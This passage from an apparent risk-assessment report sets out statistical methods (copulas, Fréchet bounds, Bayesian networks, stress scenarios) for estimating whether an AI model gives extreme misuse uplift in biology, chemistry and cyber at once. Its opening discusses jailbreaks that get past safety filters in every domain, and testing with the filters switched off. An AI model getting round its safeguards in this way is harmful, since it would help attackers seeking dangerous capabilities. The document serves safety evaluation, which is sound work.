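| Tests with the filter switched off | The 15% chance in each domain |
| One jailbreak tried in every domain | Whether the filter fails everywhere at once |
| Records of past filter failures | How often the filter fails |

The sample would have to be very large because joint extremes are rare even when failures are included. About 1 model in 330 would pass the threshold in at least two domains. Evaluators would need to test about 980 models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

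Switching the filter off is much more efficient, because every test then provides information about the dangerous case. Testing 20 models in three domains gives 60 results. Evaluators would expect nine of them to be extreme if each had a 15% chance, and almost none if each had a 0.26% chance. This is feasible, since Hong and colleagues switched safety classifiers off in their laboratory trial, though it covered only biology. Such tests would still miss partial failures, in which a filter blocks some harmful requests and lets others through.

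Testing the domains separately would not show whether the failures are shared. If each domain had its own filter, and each filter failed independently in 5% of cases, the chance of extreme uplift in each domain would still be 1%, but the chance of extreme uplift in all three would be 1 in a million. To check for shared failures, evaluators can take a jailbreak that works in one domain and try it in the other two. If it usually works there too, the domains share a weakness.

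The 5% rate of shared failure is the hardest number to estimate. The joint risk is almost exactly proportional to it, so the chance of extreme uplift in all three domains would be about 1 in 30,000 if the true rate were 1%, and about 1 in 1,500 if it were 20%. Evaluators would have to examine 59 randomly chosen models and find no shared failure just to rule out a rate of 5% with 95% confidence. Attackers will also keep looking for new jailbreaks, so a rate estimated from last year's models may be too low for this year's.

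## Calculating, comparing and reporting the joint risk

Once an analyst has chosen marginals and a copula, calculating the joint risk takes only a few lines. Suppose that a new AI model has a 1% chance of extreme uplift in each of biology, chemistry and cyber, and that every pair of domains has a Kendall's tau of 0.5. If the domains were independent, the chance of extreme uplift in all three would be 0.01³, or 1 in a million. If they were completely dependent, it would be 1 in 100. The two copulas below both use these marginals and this tau, and give answers between these limits.

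**Gaussian copula.** A tau of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.71. Because all three correlations are equal, the analyst can treat each domain's uplift as the sum of one shared factor and a part specific to the domain. The threshold z is 2.33, the 99th percentile on the Gaussian scale. If the shared factor equals m, the chance that a domain passes is Φ((√ρ m - z)/√(1 - ρ)). The domains are independent once m is known, so the chance for all three is the cube of this. Averaging over m gives

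P(all three) = ∫ φ(m) [Φ((√ρ m - z)/√(1 - ρ))]³ dm = 0.0013,

where φ is the Gaussian density and the integral covers all values of m. If the shared factor is general capability, a model two standard deviations above average has a 12% chance of passing in each domain and a 0.16% chance of passing in all three. At three standard deviations, the chances are 64% and 26%. About half of the models that pass all three thresholds come from the top 0.15% by capability.

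**Turned Clayton copula.** This needs no integral. The two-variable formula extends to three variables, with θ = 2 and p as the chance for each domain:

P(all three) = (3p^(-2) - 2)^(-1/2) = (29,998)^(-1/2) = 0.0058.

The difference arises at both steps when the domains are added one at a time. Under the Gaussian copula, 27% of the models with extreme biology uplift also have extreme chemistry uplift, and 49% of those also have extreme cyber uplift. Under the turned Clayton, the figures are 71% and 82%.

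Both copulas are also simplified vines, so the simplifying assumption adds no error here. With biology as the root, the first tree has two links, each with a tau of 0.5. The second tree links chemistry and cyber among models with equal biology uplift. In the Gaussian vine, this second-tree link has a correlation of ρ/(1 + ρ), or 0.41. In the other vine, the link is a turned Clayton with parameter θ/(1 + θ), or 2/3, which gives a tau of 0.25. A three-variable Gumbel copula gives a joint risk of 0.0049, close to the turned Clayton result, but a simplified vine could only approximate the Gumbel copula.

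### Marginals against copulas

The 1% figures are uncertain, so the next table varies them by a factor of ten in each direction. Tau remains 0.5 for the Gaussian and turned Clayton copulas.

| Chance in each domain | Independence | Gaussian | Turned Clayton | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.13% | 0.58% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 0.006% | 0.058% | 0.1% |

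The turned Clayton's estimate of the joint risk is about twice the Gaussian's when each domain has a 10% chance, four times at 1% and nine times at 0.1%. Changing all three marginals tenfold changes the turned Clayton's estimate by a factor of ten and the Gaussian's by a factor of more than twenty. Errors of this size in the marginals therefore matter more than the choice between these two copulas, although the two effects are almost equal for the rarest events. Replacing independence with either copula matters far more than both, multiplying the estimate by at least 1,300 when each domain has a 1% chance.

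An error in a single marginal has less effect. If only the biology figure rises from 1% to 10%, the joint probability rises tenfold under independence, but only 1.9 times under the Gaussian copula and 1.2 times under the turned Clayton. The rise is smaller under the copulas because chemistry and cyber are now the rarer events, and of the models that are extreme in both, 49% under the Gaussian copula and 82% under the turned Clayton were already extreme in biology. Lowering only the biology figure to 0.1% has a larger effect, reducing the joint probability by a factor of 3.8 under the Gaussian copula and 5.8 under the turned Clayton. An analyst who can run only one more uplift trial should therefore usually run it in the domain where extreme uplift seems least likely.

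Tau is uncertain too. If it is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the Gaussian copula's estimate at 1% falls from 0.13% to 0.015%, and the turned Clayton's falls from 0.58% to 0.20%. The ratio between the two estimates grows from about 4 to about 13, so the choice of copula matters more when the correlation is weaker.

### Bounds without a copula

Some limits hold whatever the dependence. The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, use only the marginal probabilities p1, p2 and p3:

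max(0, p1 + p2 + p3 - 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(p1, p2, p3)

max(p1, p2, p3) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p1 + p2 + p3).

If the chance of extreme uplift is 1% in each of the three domains, the chance of extreme uplift in all three is between 0 and 1%, and the chance in at least one is between 1% and 3%. Under complete dependence, both chances are 1%. If extreme uplifts never coincide, for example because every developer specialises in one domain, the chances are 0 and 3% respectively.

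The bounds on the chance of passing at least one threshold differ by only a factor of three, and the copula estimates fall between them, at 2.3% for the Gaussian and 1.5% for the turned Clayton. A developer that responds whenever any threshold is passed could therefore use the bounds without a copula. For a government preparing for all three threats at once, the bounds show only that the joint chance is no higher than the chance of the rarest threat.

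Pairwise evidence narrows the range. If each domain has probability p and each pair is extreme together with probability q, then

max(0, 2q - p) ≤ P(all three) ≤ q.

The lower limit comes from overlap. If 71% of the models with extreme biology uplift are also extreme in chemistry, and 71% of them are also extreme in cyber, at least 41% must be extreme in both (the percentages are rounded). With the turned Clayton's pairwise rate of 0.71%, the chance for all three must therefore lie between 0.41% and 0.71%. With the Gaussian's rate of 0.27%, it lies between 0 and 0.27%. Pairwise rates thus determine the three-way chance to within a factor of two when the links are as strong as the Clayton's, but not when they are as moderate as the Gaussian's.

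### The worst case for total harm

Complete dependence is not always the worst case for total harm. Suppose that harm in each of three domains is 10, 20 or 60 units, each with a 1% chance, and zero otherwise. Under complete dependence, the total in a bad case is 30, 60 or 180, so it reaches 90 only 1% of the time. If each bad case instead combined one harm of each size, the total would reach 90 3% of the time, which is worse for a planner who can cope only with totals below 90.

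The rearrangement algorithm searches for such an arrangement. It puts the worst outcomes for each domain in a column, then reorders one column at a time so that its largest value is in the same row as the smallest sum of the other columns. Each marginal stays the same because reordering a column doesn't change the numbers in it. In the next table, each total adds biology, chemistry and cyber in that order.

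| Step | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from complete dependence | 10 + 10 + 10 | 20 + 20 + 20 | 60 + 60 + 60 | 30 |
| Reorder biology | 60 + 10 + 10 | 20 + 20 + 20 | 10 + 60 + 60 | 60 |
| Reorder chemistry | 60 + 10 + 10 | 20 + 60 + 20 | 10 + 20 + 60 | 80 |
| Reorder cyber | 60 + 10 + 20 | 20 + 60 + 10 | 10 + 20 + 60 | 90 |

The total now reaches 90 units in 3% of cases, three times as often as under complete dependence. No arrangement could make it reach 90 more often, because these cases already account for the whole average total of 2.7 units (3% of 90). Complete dependence is still the worst case when measured by the average total in the worst 1% of cases, which is 180 units under complete dependence and 90 here.

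Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2015) describe the full procedure in *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk*. It divides the tail of each marginal into many equally likely points and shuffles each set of points. It then runs twice, once with points that slightly understate the losses and once with points that slightly overstate them. If the two results are close, they are usually near the true worst case. They warn that the algorithm can stop at an arrangement that is not the worst. Checking every arrangement is impossible, since even three domains with 20 points each have about 6 × 10³⁶ arrangements. They also give a cruder upper limit that is easy to check by hand. For three risks, the 99% Value-at-Risk of the total cannot exceed three times the largest of their 99.67th percentiles.

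The algorithm was designed for sums, but an attack that needs several abilities depends on their product. *On Majorization in Dependence Modeling* (Preischl, 2017) extends the theory to some non-linear ways of combining risks. Adding biological and cyber harm would also require a common unit, which neither version supplies. Murray and colleagues' nine cyber risk models all measure harm in dollars, however, so an analyst could use the algorithm to bound their combined loss without assuming anything about how the nine kinds of attack are linked.

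### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents the causes of the dependence between domains, which a copula only describes. The network is a diagram of events in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Two events with a shared cause become dependent without any copula.

Suppose an attacker can enter a network by two routes. Each works 50% of the time for skilled attackers and 10% of the time for unskilled ones, and half of all attackers are skilled. An analyst who ignores skill would give each route a 30% chance, treat the two as independent, and calculate a 51% chance that at least one works and a 9% chance that both do. After accounting for skill, which affects both routes, the correct figures are 47% and 13%.

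Murray and colleagues chose Bayesian networks over several alternatives. Fault trees and event trees, which lay out the combinations of events that lead to harm, are easy to follow but handle shared causes and uncertain parameters poorly. Attack graphs, which map the routes an attacker can take, become unwieldy and often need strong independence assumptions. Markov models need many states and parameters that analysts rarely observe. A Bayesian network keeps the readable structure of a tree, combines data with expert judgement, and can update its estimates when only some facts are known.

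They still assume a good deal of independence in their networks. For computational reasons, they do not condition every event on every other event. They treat alternative attack paths as independent unless the paths share steps, and they leave out the usual allowance for unmodelled routes to success. Even a fuller network would not correct for the fat tails that their expert estimates understate.

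For joint uplift, the shared causes could be general capability and the state of the safeguards, so the earlier example of a filter that covers every domain is already a small Bayesian network. An analyst can also use a network to work out what happens when a developer replaces the filter, by changing that one cause and recalculating. But if the analyst leaves out the causes that two domains share, the network treats the domains as independent, however strongly they are linked in reality. It makes sense to model the known causes explicitly and use a copula for the remaining dependence.

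### Models built only for extremes

A vine fitted to all the data can understate tail dependence, so *X-Vine Models for Multivariate Extremes* (Kiriliouk, Lee and Segers, 2023) introduces a vine for the tail alone. An X-vine has the same sequence of trees as an ordinary vine, but its first tree links variables through tail copulas, which describe dependence only in the limit of extreme values, and its later trees use ordinary pair copulas. Analysts fit the model to observations in which at least one variable is extreme. According to Nagler, the simplifying assumption holds exactly for some of the most widely used models of extremes, which makes it easier to defend for X-vines than for ordinary vines.

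Fitting an X-vine takes a lot of data. In a simulation with 4,000 observations of five variables, Kiriliouk and colleagues counted the top 200 values of each variable as extreme. Their procedure chose the correct copula family for 60% of the links overall, but for only about 10% in the last tree. They also applied the model to flight delays at 29 US airports over 3,603 days. The X-vine matched the observed tail dependence better than a standard model of extremes, which tended to overstate it, but the X-vine's estimates were more variable. No collection of uplift results is nearly as large as either sample.

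X-vines also assume an answer to the main question about the tail, which is that when each single extreme becomes ten times rarer, the joint extreme becomes ten times rarer too. This is true for the turned Clayton, whose joint probability falls from 5.8% to 0.58% to 0.058% in the earlier table, but false for the Gaussian copula. An analyst who measured the Gaussian's 3.1% at the first threshold and applied the same rule would predict 0.31% at the second and 0.031% at the third. The true values are 0.13% and 0.006%, so the predictions would be about two and five times too high. Overestimating the risk may be acceptable to a government, but it should know that the model excludes in advance the more reassuring possibility that the joint extreme becomes rarer faster than the single extremes do.

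### Generating stress scenarios

Two methods from 2026 generate extreme scenarios when the data contain few or none. Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, stretches ordinary observations into extreme ones. The method multiplies the largest value in each observation by a chosen factor s and the smaller values by less. With s = 2 and invented uplift scores of 9 for biology, 3 for cyber and 0 for chemistry, the stretched scores would be 18, 4.6 and 0. The model is still mainly a biology risk, but a more extreme one, so the scenario preserves how risk arises in the data. The analyst then keeps only the stretched observations whose loss passes the threshold. To study extreme uplift in all three domains, the analyst could define the loss as the lowest of the three scores, which is high only when all three are.

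Deo tested this on simulated reinsurance losses with ten sources of risk, using samples of 250 to 1,000 observations and a loss threshold exceeded only 0.1% of the time. A Gaussian copula with the correct marginals produced no losses above the threshold in 100,000 draws, when about 100 were expected. The stretched observations came close to the true distribution. However, the simulated risks had a t copula, so the test shows what a Gaussian copula misses when tail dependence exists, but is not evidence that uplifts have it.

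*Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) splits each extreme observation into its size and its direction (which factors are large together). Its generator learns the directions from moderately extreme observations and draws the sizes from a Pareto distribution. Gupta and Deo prove that a generator with accurate marginals still gets rare joint events wrong unless it also reproduces the dependence between extremes. Their proof covers heavy-tailed factors that can all be extreme together, so it excludes the Gaussian copula, but Deo's stretching method allows Gaussian dependence.

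Success rates fit neither method well because they cannot exceed 100%. An analyst would first have to convert uplift to a scale without a ceiling, and the generated scenarios would depend on the scale chosen. Stretching mainly produces scenarios, and Deo does not aim for an unbiased estimate of their probability. Stretching would be most useful for designing an exercise, such as one in which biology uplift is very high and cyber uplift is moderately high.

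The next table compares the options for a joint uplift estimate.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet bounds | Marginals | A range for the joint probability | The range is often too wide |
| Common-factor model | Marginals and each domain's link to capability | The full joint distribution | It misses links that bypass capability |
| Four-variable vine | The same, plus links among equally capable models | The full joint distribution | Few data exist for the later links |
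| Bayesian network | Causes and conditional probabilities | Probabilities before and after an intervention | Missing causes leave domains independent |
| X-vine | Hundreds of extreme joint observations | The joint distribution of extremes | It assumes tail dependence |
| Stress generator | Hundreds of joint observations and a measure of loss | Extreme scenarios | Scenarios depend on the scale of uplift |

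With today's evidence, the first two and a small network for shared safeguards are the most practical. The later links of a full vine would be based almost entirely on expert judgement.

### The charge of false precision

Insurance modelling shows how little data exist for estimating the tail of any AI risk. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* simulates an AI subscription service with 10,000 customers whose usage varies independently. Expected costs are about $300,000 a week, and the average in the worst 1% of weeks is only $311,000, because heavy and light users offset each other. A shock that raised every customer's costs by half would raise the total by half, or about $150,000 a week, and having more customers would not reduce that proportion. The paper gives several possible causes of such a shock, including a decline in model quality that makes every task use more computation and an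 exploit that spreads between customers.

A copula could describe such shocks, but as of May 2026 there is no AI loss history, so its tail-dependence parameter has to come from analogies such as cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents or faulty releases of new models. Tail dependence is even harder to estimate for misuse. Cloud outages may show how often many customers suffer losses together, but not whether a model that helps people make pathogens also helps them break into networks.

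This supports the strongest objection to the calculation, which is that 0.13% looks like a measurement but comes from three assumed marginals, an assumed tau and an assumed copula family. A minister who sees it in a briefing may not know that another reasonable copula gives a figure four times as high. Jackson and colleagues' warning about adding uncertain parameters applies here, since a vine can combine several guesses into a number that looks more reliable than any of them.

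The usual reply is that leaving dependence out is also an assumption, and often an extreme one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in 1 of 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 1 of 10 if they are perfectly correlated. Multiplying the ten probabilities assumes independence, which gives the lower risk. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of their weaknesses are shared, so independence would be a poor default there.

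The reply is right about independence but does not justify any particular copula. Evidence that the domains are linked makes a joint risk of 1 in a million hard to defend, without establishing whether the risk is 0.13% or 0.58%. An analyst can accept both arguments by reporting a range and checking whether the decision changes within it.

Suppose a government would fund a joint response to biological, chemical and cyber threats if the chance of all three exceeded some limit. If the limit is 0.01%, both copulas give a higher chance and only independence gives a lower one, so the government should act without waiting to learn which copula is right. If the limit is 2%, even complete dependence gives a lower chance, so no copula is needed. If the limit is 0.2%, the Gaussian copula gives a lower chance and the turned Clayton a higher one. The choice of copula is worth further research only in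 this last case. All three conclusions depend on the 1% marginals. With marginals of 10%, both copulas would give a chance above all three limits.

### A reporting form

A joint risk estimate is useful only if readers can see what went into it. Seven entries are enough:

1. **Event.** Whether the estimate covers extreme uplift in all domains, in at least one, or a total, and the threshold in each domain.
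2. **Population.** Whether the probability describes variation across models, uncertainty about one model, or variation across attackers, and which users and safeguards it assumes.
3. **Marginals.** The chance of passing each threshold, with a plausible range and the date of the models behind it.
4. **Evidence on dependence.** What comes from uplift trials, what from benchmark scores and what from judgement.
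5. **Range across copulas.** Results for at least one family with tail dependence and one without, using the same marginals and tau.
6. **Bounds.** The Fréchet bounds, which remain valid if every copula is wrong.
7. **Most influential assumption.** The input that changes the answer most when the analyst moves each one through its plausible range.

Rounding to one or two digits, or writing 1 in 750 instead of 0.00133, also helps avoid a false impression of accuracy. For the last entry, the analyst should change one assumption at a time and rerun the whole calculation. Here is the form for this section's example, with illustrative probabilities.

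| Entry | Illustrative report |
|---|---|
| Event | Novice uplift above a fixed threshold in biology, chemistry and cyber, all from the same AI model |
| Population | The next frontier model, before any testing, with its safeguards switched off |
| Marginals | 1% in each domain, with a plausible range of 0.1% to 10% |
| Evidence on dependence | Benchmark scores rise together across domains. No uplift trials cover many models in all three. The tau of 0.5 is assumed. |
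| Range across copulas | About 1 in 750 (Gaussian) to 1 in 170 (turned Clayton). Independence would give 1 in a million. |
| Bounds | 0 to 1% for all three domains, and 1% to 3% for at least one, if the marginals are 1% |
| Most influential assumption | The marginals. If all three were 10%, the range across copulas would be 3.1% to 5.8%. If all three were 0.1%, it would be 0.006% to 0.058%. |
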